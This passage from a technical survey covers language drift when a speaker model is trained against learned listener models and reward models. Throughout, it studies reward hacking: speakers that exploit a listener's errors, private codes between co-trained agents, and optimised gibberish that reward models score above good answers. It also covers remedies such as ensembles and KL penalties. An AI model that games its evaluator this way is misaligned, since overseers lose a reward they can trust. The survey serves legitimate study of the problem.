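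where $a$ is the variance of the goal, $b$ is the variance of the error and $c$ is their covariance. Suppose the goal varies twice as much as the error and the two are unrelated, so that $a = 2$, $b = 1$ and $c = 0$. The fraction is then two thirds, and raising the measure by 12 points would raise the goal by 8. The product of experts has this pattern, with a smaller return.

For the goal to fall as the measure rises, $a + c$ must be negative, which means that the error tends to be large where the goal is low. This can happen only if the error varies more than the goal, because a covariance can't exceed $\sqrt{ab}$ in size. Majka and El-Mhamdi rule it out by assuming that the goal varies more. Success rates don't follow a normal distribution, so the formula is an illustration and not a model of the experiment, but it suggests looking for messages that people find hard and the listener rates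 very highly.

Such messages involve the other mechanism that Demski and Garrabrant describe, in which optimisation moves outside the range where the measure worked. The fixed listener learned from human captions, and a reranker stays close to those because it can only choose from what the captioner proposes. Multi-task training and fine-tuning can make the speaker produce word sequences that neither the captioner nor a person would write, and the listener has to score those too.

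Reranking 20 samples can make a caption at most 20 times as likely as it was before, because only a caption among those samples can be chosen. If the listener overrates the captioner's ordinary captions by an average of 0.1 percentage points, it can overrate the reranker's choices by at most 2 points on average. Demski and Garrabrant give the same kind of guarantee for quantilizers, which choose at random from the best few per cent of a trusted set of options. Fine-tuning has no such limit unless a penalty imposes one, so it can make a very rare phrase common.

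The reranker can only choose among the 20 captions, so if none of them distinguishes the two pictures, its output won't either. Lazaridou and colleagues expected this to be a problem for general language models, whose samples might not fit the situation at all.

### Results with larger models

Later experiments show that a speaker can change its language in response to a model's reward and still become more useful to people. In *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023) trained ClipCap, a captioner built on the language model GPT-2, with CLIP as a fixed listener. CLIP is a network that scores how well a text matches a picture, and it was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. For each caption, CLIP had to pick the target from 100 images, and the reward was the log of the probability it gave the target.

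Dessì and colleagues then asked people to use a caption to find the target among ten similar images, with 500 sets of images for each type of caption. People succeeded 36.2% of the time with captions from the original captioner and 47.6% with captions from the reward-trained one. The gain of 11 points is nearly twice its 95% margin of error. Human-written captions gave 42.8%, but they are a weak baseline because they came from web pages, where a caption such as "digital art" may have made sense beside an article but doesn't help much in picking one image out of ten.

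The trained speaker had moved away from those captions. On the web data, its score on a standard measure of similarity to the human texts fell from 87 to 55. Much of the wording it dropped was vague, and it used more colour words and other plain visual terms. A speaker can therefore depart from its training text without becoming harder to understand, particularly if that text was poor.

Two factors could plausibly explain why this speaker succeeded with people when Lazaridou and colleagues' fine-tuned speaker did not. CLIP was trained on far more language than a listener trained on cartoon captions, which should make its errors harder to find. Dessì and colleagues also used a very small learning rate, so each update changed the speaker only slightly. However, their test with people did not vary either factor.

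Speakers can also learn from a listener model how to adapt to a person during a conversation. Vaduguru and colleagues trained a 12-billion-parameter model entirely in simulated games, rewarding short descriptions that worked. People then played 20-turn games with it, with each of four photographs coming up five times. Over a game, its messages became 41% shorter while people's success rose by about 15%. A version rewarded only for success was more accurate, but its messages were much longer and it did not improve as the game went on.

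The gains have varied even within one study. Wright and Suhr raised a speaker's success rate with people from 75.2% to 86.0% by rewarding it for succeeding with an ordinary model listener. Another of their reward schemes produced a speaker that did well with a model listener but slightly worse with people than the untrained speaker did.

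## How can a message succeed with the model and fail with a person?

When a speaker does better with its learned listener than with people, its messages may be ungrammatical (structural drift) or false (semantic drift), or the model may interpret them differently from a person (pragmatic drift). Lazaridou and colleagues use these terms and propose a measure for each kind of drift.

### Three kinds of drift

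Structural drift is a loss of fluency. The speaker that Lazaridou and colleagues fine-tuned without a KL penalty described one scene as "it is camping camping", with the last word repeated again and again. They measure this kind of drift with a separate language model that never sees the picture. The score of a message $u$ with words $w_1, w_2, \dots$ is its log-probability:

$$\log p(u) = \sum_i \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

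Each term is the log-probability of the next word given the words before it. Messages from the greedy captioner averaged −8.6, those from the multi-task speaker (λ = 0.1) averaged −18.1, and those from the speaker without the penalty averaged −442.

Semantic drift means that a message no longer fits the target. One of the rerankers produced "the tent is in the tree", apparently using "tree" to mean the ground. Lazaridou and colleagues measured this drift by $\log p(u \mid i_t)$, the message's log-probability under a captioning model that sees the target image $i_t$. They also counted how many of the message's content words appeared in the human captions supplied with the image.

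In pragmatic drift, the learned listener interprets a message differently than people would, even if the message is fluent and true. No score computed from the text can detect this, so Lazaridou and colleagues measure it by the listener-human gap. This measure is imperfect because ungrammatical and false messages can also widen the gap.

Log-probabilities can also be a poor guide to whether people will understand a caption. The noisy-channel reranker scored worse than the greedy captioner on both log-probabilities, although people understood its captions better. Captions chosen to distinguish between two similar pictures are often less typical. Word overlap with the human captions significantly predicted people's success for six of the nine English-using speakers, while log-probability given the image did so for none.

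Message length can also distort the structural score. In one experiment in *Know your audience* (Singh, Saxe and colleagues, 2022), the average log-probability of a caption rose from −33 to −17 during training, probably because the captions got shorter. The average per token (a word or part of a word) fell from −4.2 to −7.1, which suggests more drift. Repetition can inflate the per-token average, though. One speaker in the paper scored better when it began to repeat itself, because after a few repeats a language model assigns a higher probability to further repetition.

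### A private meaning for a true sentence

Lazaridou and colleagues tested whether pragmatic drift can happen without the other two kinds. Their speaker could only choose among human-written captions of the target, so every message was fluent and true. The speaker was a product-of-experts reranker and trained with a joint listener. Three versions differed in whether training could also change the agents' vision networks, which turn pictures into numbers. The table gives success rates in per cent and the gap in percentage points.

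| Parts trained | Joint listener | People | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reranker | 88 | 92 | −4 |
| Reranker and speaker's vision network | 92 | 90 | +2 |
| Reranker and both vision networks | 96 | 88 | +8 |

The gap between success with the model and success with people grew by 12 points, as success with the model rose by eight points and success with people fell by four. If each version received 400 human judgements and the joint listener played all 1,000 difficult pairs, the 95% margin of error on the gap's growth is about 5 points. The fall in human success on its own is barely within the margin of error.

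In one test game the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. A person could only guess, but the listener model picked the target. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the sentence had gained an extra meaning for the two models, such as "Mike has a yellow hat" or even "the picture with darker pixels".

Such a meaning can develop even if the captions don't change. Suppose the speaker happens to send "Mike has a hat" slightly more often when the target has a yellow hat. The joint listener learns the correct answer after every game, so it starts to favour yellow hats when it receives that sentence. The speaker then earns more reward for sending the sentence when the target has a yellow hat, so it does this more often. Training the vision networks gives the pair more features to use in such a code.

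A single correct choice between two pictures could also be luck, and Lazaridou and colleagues did not test which feature the listener used. The growing gap between the model's accuracy and people's is better evidence. If the model always understands messages of this kind and people always guess, getting half of them right, such messages need to make up only 16% of the total to produce a gap of 8 points.

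### Why fluency alone does not preserve meaning

Most speakers write their own messages, so their designers cannot guarantee fluency and truth in this way. One remedy is to reward fluency, which Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) tested with a translation game in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*. The speaker translates a French sentence into English, and the listener translates the English into German. The speaker's reward is the log-probability that the listener assigns to the correct German sentence, and the listener also trains on that sentence.

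Both agents had first learned to translate from transcripts of talks. They then played the game using picture captions, without seeing the correct English translations. Lee and colleagues scored both translations with BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one. The German score measures communicative success, and a fall in the English score indicates drift.

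| Training in the game | English | German |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Listener only | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both agents, rewarded for success | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both agents, success and fluency | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Both agents, success, fluency and match to the picture | 23.7 | 27.9 |

When success was the only reward, the German score rose by 8 points and the English score fell by 15. Training the listener alone raised the German score by 6 points, so letting the speaker change too added only about 2 points and cut the English score by more than half.

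One speaker started using "punk" for "child", and did so in 15 of the 35 test sentences where the human caption had "child", although nothing in the training data linked the two words. The listener still produced the German word for child.

To reward fluency, Lee and colleagues added the English message's log-probability under a language model trained on Wikipedia articles. This brought back much of the grammar but less of the content. For a picture of an old man in a black jacket, the speaker wrote a nearly fluent sentence about an old man in a jacket, without the colour, and the German translation left it out too. In a test on transcripts of talks, the speaker used the word "to" in 55% of the places where the human translation had it, up from 22% without the fluency reward. For adjectives, the share fell from 32% to 21%.

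The language model scores a message without access to its intended meaning, so it doesn't favour "a black jacket" over "a jacket" for being more accurate. It also gives common words higher probabilities, which encourages the speaker to drop specific ones. Lee and colleagues therefore added a third reward for how well the message matched the picture, judged by a model trained on pictures and captions. The share for adjectives rose to 33%. Without this third reward, the speaker's messages had been slightly more probable English but worse translations, so a measure of structural drift alone would have ranked that speaker higher.

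The result also depends heavily on the text used to train the language model behind the fluency reward. When that text was picture captions instead of Wikipedia, the English score was 25.1 without the picture reward and 26.2 with it. The study had no human listeners, so its scores measure how far the English moved from human captions. Only examples such as "punk" show directly that a reader would be misled.

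Current language models drift too. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) study models that write out their reasoning and earn reward only for a correct final answer. They define drift as the average KL divergence between human language and the model's, and prove that this kind of reward sets no upper limit on it. The wording of the reasoning can change in any way that leaves the correct answer equally likely. Models trained in separate runs from the same starting model also developed different language habits.

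Sullivan and Koller also prove that any fixed limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model could theoretically reach, but they do not establish how much a limit lowers reward in practice. In Lee and colleagues' game, the rewards that kept the English closer to ordinary usage also improved the German.

### How a speaker adapts to what its listener can see

A speaker adapts even to a listener that never changes. Singh and colleagues showed this by training a speaker with two fixed listeners. They took the idea from Dixit, a board game in which a player describes a picture and scores if some, but not all, of the other players recognise it.

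The speaker received a reward of 1 if only the first listener picked the target from four images, −1 if only the second did, and 0 otherwise. Both listeners were copies of the same vision-language model. The first received normal images, while the second received them in greyscale, blurred, or cropped to the top-right quarter. The speaker could learn how the two differed only from the reward.

Before training, 56% of the captions for pictures of coloured clothes contained a colour word and 64% contained a clothing word. When a second listener saw the pictures in greyscale, all the captions contained a colour word and none contained a clothing word, and "the yellow jacket with a black hood" became "yellow". When the second listener saw blurred pictures instead, colour words almost disappeared, and the caption for the same picture became "a hooded jacket". A speaker trained with the first listener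 alone used more words of both kinds.

These captions use ordinary English words, but how useful the words are depends on who receives them. A person who cannot tell colours apart would learn nothing from "yellow". Normal training neither rewards nor penalises a speaker for confusing people, so a speaker whose listener model picks up fine differences in shade can learn to rely on them, whether or not people notice them.

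The reward can even rise while understanding gets worse. When Singh and colleagues' speaker was trained on ordinary photographs, the share of its captions containing colour words rose from 3% to 99%, and phrases such as "a red and white" replaced descriptions of people and objects. Both listeners became far less accurate, but the greyscale listener lost more accuracy, so the speaker's reward went up. The study did not test the captions on people.

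### Different conclusions from the same words

A model and a person can draw different conclusions from the same message even when they see the same things. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) measured this with a party game in which the speaker gives a clue to a number between 0 and 100 on a scale between two opposites. For example, "early winter" was the clue for 70 on a scale from hot to cold, and people's guesses averaged 76. The experiments used 50 pairs of opposites, with two target numbers each, and 40 human guesses per clue.

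The best language models were nearly as accurate as people, and their average guesses usually correlated with people's at above 0.9. But the models' guesses varied much less than people's. Where people disagreed about a clue, a model tended to put most of its probability on a few numbers.

A listener model's overconfidence matters when its guesses determine the speaker's reward. Suppose 60% of people take a message to mean the target picture and 40% take it to mean another. A model can also rank the target first but give it a probability of 95%. The speaker's log loss is then 0.05, whereas it would be 0.51 with a listener that matched the split among people. If the model instead picks its most probable picture, it chooses the target every time. In both cases the speaker has almost no reason to find a clearer message, even though four in ten people would misunderstand this one.

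In the same study, a language model also wrote clues. In one version, it drafted 32 clues and weighted each by the probability that the same model, acting as the listener, would guess the target from it. This applies the noisy-channel formula without any training. The table shows the average distance between the guesses and the target, so lower numbers are better.

| Clues | Same model guesses | Different model guesses | People guess |
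|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model's clues, no weighting | 12.3 | 12.7 | 14.2 |
| Model's clues, weighted by its own guesses | 6.8 | 8.6 | 11.6 |
| Human clues | 9.9 | 8.5 | 9.0 |

The weighting cut the error by 5.5 points when the same model guessed, 4.1 when a different model guessed and 2.6 when people did. The model guessed more accurately from its own weighted clues than from human ones, but people guessed less accurately from them. The human clues had an advantage with people, however, because the experimenters had tested six for each target on people and kept the best, which in effect fitted those clues to people as the weighting had fitted the model's clues to the model.

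In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026) told three vision-language models to ask for clarification in a reference game whenever they were unsure. The models often failed to recognise that they were unsure, or to respond with a suitable request.

People can also understand a message that the model does not. In *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models*, Tan, Prystawski and Boyce (2025) gave people and models descriptions from games in which players had repeatedly referred to the same abstract shapes. Without relevant context from earlier rounds, the models did better than chance but much worse than people. A speaker trained with such a listener would lose reward for descriptions that people understand.

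### Do people fill in what a message leaves out?

Short messages rely on the listener to infer what is left unsaid. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, tested whether people do this with a machine's messages under time pressure. Their 114 participants watched 24 changing readings from four drones and clicked on any that became critical. Before each 17-second scene, a briefing covered either 75% or 30% of the problems to come.

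About half of the participants had an assistant that announced each problem in full ("drone 3, battery low"), in the order the problems appeared, until its speaking time ran out. The others had a planner that chose its alerts by simulating what a listener with the same briefing would believe. If the briefing had mentioned drone 3's battery, the planner could say just "battery low" and use the saved time for another problem.

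People did fill in the missing details. After a shortened alert, their first click was correct 92.7% of the time, compared with an expected 29% for someone who relied on the words alone. By the end of the scene, they had acted correctly on 95.3% of shortened alerts and 97.9% of full ones. This measure favors the shortened alerts, because a click on any problem that fitted the alert counted as correct. People caught 97.3% of the problems named in full, but only 72.7% of those covered by the most ambiguous alerts.

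Overall, participants with the planner caught 85.8% of the problems, against 78.5% for the others. Earlier simulations had correctly predicted that the planner would help and that people would fill in what short messages left out, but they had also predicted the largest benefit for the best-informed listeners. Das, Demberg and Feit instead found that the planner helped by 11.5 points when the briefing had covered few of the problems, and by a non-significant 3.3 points when it had covered most of them. A likely reason is that the planner announced 94% of the problems missing from the briefings, while the other assistant announced 38%.

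The planner's choice of problems, its timing and its brevity all differed from the other assistant's, so the study can't isolate the effect of the short alerts. The planner also had the exact contents of each briefing, which a system outside the laboratory would have to estimate. How readily people fill in details may also depend on the speaker. Das, Demberg and Feit cite an experiment in which people read less into an ambiguous message when they were told ChatGPT had written it.

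### Which kinds of drift a fixed listener prevents

A fixed listener prevents the kind of drift behind "punk" and "Mike has a hat", because it cannot learn a private code.

Structural drift is still possible with a fixed listener, because the listener may be confident about strings unlike anything in its training data. Semantic drift is also possible if false messages earn reward. In another version of their experiment, Singh and colleagues had the normal and greyscale listeners score how well the speaker's caption matched the target, with no other pictures to compare. The speaker's reward was the normal listener's score minus the greyscale listener's. Both listeners were fixed, but the speaker tended to name the same colour for every picture.

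Pragmatic drift can still occur because the listener differed from people from the start. The clue-writing model in *On the Same Wavelength?* had never trained with any listener, yet weighting its clues by its own guesses helped about twice as much when the model was guessing as when people were.

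## Why does a fixed listener reward nonsense, and do several listeners prevent it?

A fixed listener may contain a private code by accident, even though it cannot learn one. It has to pick an image for every message, including strings unlike anything in its training data, and its choices for those strings are arbitrary but consistent. A speaker that discovers these choices can get nearly full reward with messages that mean nothing to anyone else.

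### Why a listener can be confident about gibberish

The listener's probabilities over the images add up to one for every message, so it has no way to reject a message as unintelligible. It can indicate uncertainty only by giving the images similar probabilities, and it was never trained to do this for strange strings, because every message in its training data described one of the images.

The listener's confidence depends on how far apart the scores are. In the earlier example, "the red circle" scored 3, 1 and 1, which gave the target a probability of 79%. A meaningless string might produce scores twice as large, 6, 2 and 2, which would raise the target's probability to 96%, so the speaker would receive a higher reward for the nonsense than for the description.

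Nonsense strings that a listener rewards can be rare and still do harm, because training searches for them. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found that leading reward models gave random strings low scores but scored optimised gibberish above good answers.

### Fifteen tokens or 51,000

The risk of rewarding nonsense grows with the number of strings the speaker can try. Wang and colleagues trained speakers for games with three images of coloured shapes, using a vocabulary of either the 15 tokens needed for the game's captions or all of GPT-2's roughly 51,000 tokens. The listeners learned from the same kind of captions in both cases. A message could have up to ten tokens, which allows about $6 \times 10^{11}$ full-length messages with the small vocabulary and about $10^{47}$ with the large one.

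The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over ten runs. Guessing would succeed 33% of the time.

| Vocabulary | Training listener, familiar games | Training listener, new games | Held-out listener, new games | Tokens that belong to the domain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 15 tokens | 99 | 90 | 80 | 100 |
| 51,000 tokens | 98 | 94 | 36 | 1 |

The speaker with the large vocabulary scored 94% on new games, so it had not simply memorised its training games. It had learned a code that worked for new images but only with one listener.

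The code may come from the way a listener stores words. It keeps a list of numbers for each token, and if a token never occurs in a caption, its numbers probably stay at their random starting values throughout training. By chance, some of these numbers will push the listener towards red images or circles, and a listener with different starting values will react differently. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the finding that a speaker can succeed with one listener and do little better than chance with another.

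The speaker with 15 tokens also did 10 points worse with a held-out listener on new games. It had only sensible words to choose from, but could still combine them in ways that suited its own listener.

No people took part, and the held-out listeners were also models. These models had the same design as the training listeners and learned from the same kind of captions, so a message could work with all of them and still confuse a person.

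### Training on an average of listeners

Wang and colleagues blame the nonsense on poor calibration, meaning that the listener's confidence does not match how often it is right. They measured a listener's doubt about a message by its entropy:

$$H(u) = -\sum_t L(t \mid u) \log L(t \mid u)$$

Entropy is zero when the listener gives one image all the probability and reaches $\log 3$, about 1.1, when it gives three images equal probabilities. Ideally, it would be near zero for true captions and near 1.1 for messages with no familiar tokens. A single listener had very low entropy for both.

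They tried two remedies. A listener ensemble replaces the single probability with the average over $n$ listeners:

$$\frac{L_1(t \mid u) + L_2(t \mid u) + \dots + L_n(t \mid u)}{n}$$

The listeners started from different random weights, learned from different sets of games and shared no parts. Dropout imitates a group with just one listener by running it $n$ times, each time with a different random 10% of the network's units switched off, and averaging the answers.

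The ensemble was much less certain about unfamiliar messages, but dropout hardly helped, even when it switched off 20% or 30% of the units. All the dropout passes use the same underlying weights, so they probably have the same accidental reactions.

This comparison is biased toward the ensemble because the unfamiliar messages came from a speaker trained on a single listener, so training had already selected them for making that one network confident. The other networks' uncertainty shows that the code was private to that listener, but nonsense messages that make the whole ensemble confident may still exist.

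Training new speakers on the ensembles is a better test, because training can find weaknesses in each speaker's own ensemble. Wang and colleagues used ensembles of 10, 20 and 30 listeners. The gap between training and held-out listeners narrowed as the ensemble grew, but extra dropout passes did not close it. With 30 listeners, the share of in-domain tokens rose from 1% to 48%, although this average is uncertain by about 12 points.

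Even so, half of the tokens came from outside the domain, and the speaker often repeated the familiar ones. Familiar tokens don't guarantee a correct message either, since "red green shape" would score 100% for any target.

Wang and colleagues measured how far the speakers' messages were in meaning from the true captions, representing words as lists of numbers that are similar for related words. When they used the sum over all the words, the distance was 13.0 for a speaker trained on one listener and 10.4 for one trained on 30. But repeated words can distort the sum, and when they counted only the first word, the distances were 8.7 and 8.5. The ensemble clearly made messages work with more models, but it is unknown whether it made them clear enough for a person.

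### A worked example

Suppose one listener gives the target a probability of 0.99 after a gibberish string and 0.95 after "red circle". The losses are 0.01 and 0.05, so training favours the gibberish. The table adds four more listeners, again with invented numbers. The last row shows a second gibberish string, after which all five listeners give the target a high probability.

| Message | Probability of the target for each listener | Mean | Loss |
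|---|---|---:|---:|
| First gibberish string | 0.99, 0.05, 0.40, 0.02, 0.30 | 0.352 | 1.04 |
| "red circle" | 0.95, 0.94, 0.96, 0.93, 0.95 | 0.946 | 0.056 |
| Second gibberish string | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.99, 0.98 | 0.982 | 0.018 |

The honest phrase, "red circle", now easily beats the first string. A probability cannot exceed one, so a single fooled listener can add at most 0.2 to the mean of five. Even a string that made four listeners completely certain of the target would beat "red circle" only if the fifth gave the target at least 0.73.

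The protection is weaker in difficult games. If the best honest description scores only 0.6, a string that fools three of the five listeners scores higher, with a mean of 0.73, even when the other two are guessing.

The ensemble does not protect against the second string, because that string has the lowest loss of the three and the listeners agree about it as closely as they do about "red circle".

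### How reward models behave under the same pressure

Most of the evidence on shared errors comes from preference reward models, which researchers have studied more than listeners. Because human judgements are expensive there too, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for about 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained a language model using one of the smaller models as its reward. The gold score at first rose along with the small model's score, but later fell while the small model's score kept rising.

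The pattern was regular enough to predict. When the language model wrote $n$ answers and the small reward model picked the best, the gold score followed

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, $\alpha$ reflects the early benefit and $\beta$ the growing harm. The score peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$ and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula on up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more labels gave better gold scores.

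Ensembles were an obvious remedy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) points out that a plain average can still favor an answer that only one model overrates. This matters more for reward scores than for a listener's probabilities, because reward scores have no upper limit. If four models score an answer 0 and the fifth scores it 20, the mean is 4. One alternative uses the lowest score in the ensemble, and another lowers the mean when the models disagree. Neither would stop the second gibberish string in the example.

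The models in an ensemble also have to differ enough. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

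In one summarisation experiment, summaries chosen by averaging the scores of five models with separate pretraining beat ordinary summaries 90% of the time, according to a larger reward model. The figure was 87.3% for five models that shared their pretraining and 85.3% for a single model.

Some errors survived even when the reward models were pretrained separately. About 8% of the answers in the data for a helpful assistant were lists, but after training on the ensemble, roughly 50% were. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. All the reward models in the ensemble favoured these habits.

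Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to ensemble members tending to disagree on borderline cases that resemble the training data, while far from that data they may all extrapolate the same pattern in the same wrong direction. The explanation also applies to dropout.

Wang and colleagues' listeners had no common pretraining, which probably made them unusually diverse. A listener built now would more likely start from a pretrained vision-language model, and 30 fine-tuned copies of it would have much more in common. Ensembles designed to need less compute share even more between members. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes some that put several small output layers on one network and others that give each member its own small set of added weights (LoRA). The LoRA design worked better in one comparison.

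### How much an extra listener is worth

A formula shows what averaging can and cannot remove. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split the error of judge $j$ into a part $c$ that all $J$ judges share and an independent part $u_j$. The variance of the average error is then

$$\operatorname{Var}(c) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J}$$

If the shared and independent parts of the error each have a variance of 1, a single listener has an error variance of 2. Averaging five listeners reduces it to 1.2 and averaging thirty reduces it to 1.03, but no number of listeners can reduce it below 1, because averaging doesn't remove the shared error.

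Searching through more candidates makes the remaining error worse. When the judges pick the best of $K$ answers, they overrate their choice by an average of at most

$$\sqrt{2v \log K}$$

where $v$ is the variance of the average error. The bound assumes that extreme errors are no more common than in a normal distribution, and leaves out any constant error that affects all the answers equally. In the example, five judges lower the bound by 23%. Increasing the number of candidates from 20 to about 150 raises it back to where it was.

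The judges' disagreement depends only on the independent parts of their errors, so it can't be used to detect an error they all share. Afrin and Shihab prove that a shared error can't be detected from the scores alone. If every judge overrates lists by the same amount, for example, the scores look exactly as they would if lists really were better. Detecting the error takes outside evidence, such as what people chose. A held-out listener of the same kind may not help, because it may have the same fault.

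In one audit by Afrin and Shihab, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. Adding more judges that were equally similar could raise this to only about 1.8, however many were added. The true value may be higher, because they measured the judges' errors against another model's scores, and random errors in those scores look like errors shared by all four judges.

They also tested five judges on mathematics problems, where the correct answers are known. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 problems. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32, but the answer with the highest average score from the five judges was correct for only 10% of the problems. This was 2.8 percentage points better than the average result for a single judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores, including taking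 the lowest, was clearly better than the plain average.

A more sophisticated judge may not solve the problem either. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence on reward models that reason before giving a score. These did better than simpler ones on test data, but the advantage shrank and often reversed when the scores were used for training. It also covers repeated retraining of reward models on new human feedback, which slowed over-optimisation but helped less with each round.

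Other methods update the reward model while the language model trains. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) does this with small updates that use information from the language model. If a learned listener is updated during training with the speaker's intended target as the label, it learns the private code instead of rejecting it. The label has to be the image that a person picked after reading the message.

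### Is a KL penalty enough?

A KL penalty can outweigh the reward a speaker gains from pure gibberish. Suppose a speaker always sends the same ten tokens for a certain target, and its starting model gives each token a probability of 1 in 100,000. The divergence is $10 \times \log 100{,}000$, or about 115, so the penalty at $\beta = 0.02$ is 2.3. If rewards run from −1 to 1, going from certain failure to certain success raises the reward by only 2.

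A single odd word still adds little to the penalty, as the earlier calculation showed, and a normal sentence with a private meaning may add almost nothing. The penalty also works only if the starting model already writes English. Wang and colleagues' speakers learned from the listener's feedback without first learning to write captions, so penalizing them for moving away from their starting point would not have kept them close to English.

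In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping training early. The gold score at any given distance from the starting model was about the same with or without it, although they caution that this may depend on their settings. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the penalty does not correct a reward model's errors. In their experiments, ensembles gave a higher reward at the same distance from the starting model, so the two methods can work together.

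Limiting drift may also have a price, according to Sullivan and Koller's theorem about reasoning models rewarded for correct answers. Their measure of drift is the average of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, \pi)$ over the questions, where $P$ is the distribution of human language and $\pi$ is the model. For every limit $\varepsilon$ on drift, there is a looser limit $\delta$ that allows a higher reward:

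$$\max_{\text{drift} \le \delta} R(\pi) \; > \; \max_{\text{drift} \le \varepsilon} R(\pi)$$

The proof compares two models. The first earns the highest possible reward by always giving the answer most likely to be correct. Its drift is infinite because it never gives the other answers, all of which have at least a small probability in human language. The second is the best model within the limit $\varepsilon$. A mixture of the two uses the first model for one question in a hundred, chosen at random, and the second for the rest. This mixture earns more than the second model, and its drift is finite because it can still produce every answer. Since the second model is the best within the limit, the mixture's drift must exceed $\varepsilon$.

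The theorem does not apply directly to the usual KL penalty, which measures divergence in the opposite direction. A speaker that always calls a target "the red circle" has infinite drift by Sullivan and Koller's definition, because people sometimes use other words. If the starting model used that phrase one time in a hundred, the usual divergence is $\log 100$, or 4.6, and the penalty is 0.09 at $\beta = 0.02$. A perfect speaker can therefore have a finite divergence from its starting model, so a loose enough limit would not lower its reward, though a tight one could.

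The drift in the theorem may also be entirely in the answers, because a model drifts by this definition if it becomes more confident in the right answer, even if the wording of its reasoning stays the same. Sullivan and Koller respond that this is still language drift, because if human-looking reasoning were followed by the right answer on a problem that people usually get wrong, the reasoning would no longer have its ordinary meaning.

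Sullivan and Koller's experiments compared reinforcement learning with imitation of written solutions, using three small models and school mathematics problems, and did not test the theorem. Other models tried to guess each final answer from part of the reasoning. Guessing was harder after reinforcement learning than after imitation for two of the three trained models. The third showed almost no difference, and it could already solve many of the problems before training. Drift may therefore be greater when a model has to discover new behaviour, which would be a reason to start a speaker from a competent captioner.

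The theorem counts correct answers, which are worth having, but part of the reward from a learned listener may come from the listener's mistakes, so losing some of that reward can be an advantage. When Lazaridou and colleagues fine-tuned a speaker with a KL penalty, it did slightly worse with its joint listener but better with people.

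## Does a listener closer to human behaviour give a better reward?

Averaging several listeners does not remove the errors they share. Another remedy is to make the listener behave more like a person. Since people are the limit of this approach, an experiment that gives the same messages to people and to a model indicates how much it could help.

Tang, Mao and Suhr (2024), in *Grounding Language in Multi-Perspective Referential Communication*, ran this comparison in simulated rooms. The speaker and the listener see the same three balls from different places. Only the speaker sees the target in a different colour, so it has to describe where the ball is. LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model, wrote descriptions for 200 scenes. For each description, a second copy of LLaVA picked a ball, and so did three people. The researchers then trained speakers on either the model's choices or the people's.

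They tried four training methods. The best one also learns from mistakes. If the listener picks ball $\hat{t}$ when the speaker meant ball $t$, the description $u$ probably fits $\hat{t}$ better, so the reward is

$$S(u \mid \hat{t}) - S(u \mid t)$$

where $S(u \mid t)$ is the probability that the speaker describes ball $t$ with $u$. A correct choice earns 1. The table gives each speaker's success rate with people, in per cent, on 195 new scenes. The untrained speaker scored 59.7%.

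| Training method | Model's choices | People's choices |
|---|---:|---:|
| Contrast the two balls after a failure | 60.9 | 62.1 |
| Reward successes only | 61.5 | 65.6 |
| Treat every message as describing the ball picked | 62.1 | 66.0 |
| Reward the difference in probability | 66.7 | 69.2 |

People's choices gave a better speaker than the model's with every method, by about three points on average. The method mattered more, with six or seven points between the worst and the best. The comparison also favoured people, who supplied 600 choices against the model's 200. The model's choices still improved the speaker, even though it was a poor listener that found the right ball from LLaVA's descriptions less than 45% of the time, when guessing would give 33%.

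### Predicting where a person looks

Wright and Suhr looked for a cheaper source of data on human behaviour. People start searching a picture before a description is finished, and their eye movements show how far they have got. Mondal (2024), in *Look Hear*, recorded these eye movements while people listened to descriptions of objects in photographs.

Wright and Suhr paired each word with the last point a person looked at before the next word began, if there was one, allowing 200 milliseconds for hearing. They used the resulting 16,982 eye-movement paths for 1,799 descriptions to train Molmo, a vision-language model that can point to places in a picture. The trained gaze listener receives the picture and the words one at a time, and predicts where a person would look after each word. On new examples, its path ended on the target 84.4% of the time, compared with 66.7% for Mondal's earlier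 model.

Every path in the training data came from someone who found the object. The gaze listener therefore had no examples of how people's eyes move when a description misleads them, although a speaker in training produces many such descriptions.

### Turning a path into a reward

The speaker was another copy of Molmo. Wright and Suhr tried four rules for rewarding its words. Let $g_0$ be the starting point of the gaze, which they placed at random outside the target's box, and $g_t$ the predicted point after word $t$. The any-hit rule gives every word the same reward:

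$$r_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if any point of the path is inside the box} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The last-point rule does the same but counts only the final point. The before-first-hit rule rewards the words up to the moment the gaze first enters the box, along with the marker that ends the message. The shaping rule rewards each word for the progress it brings:

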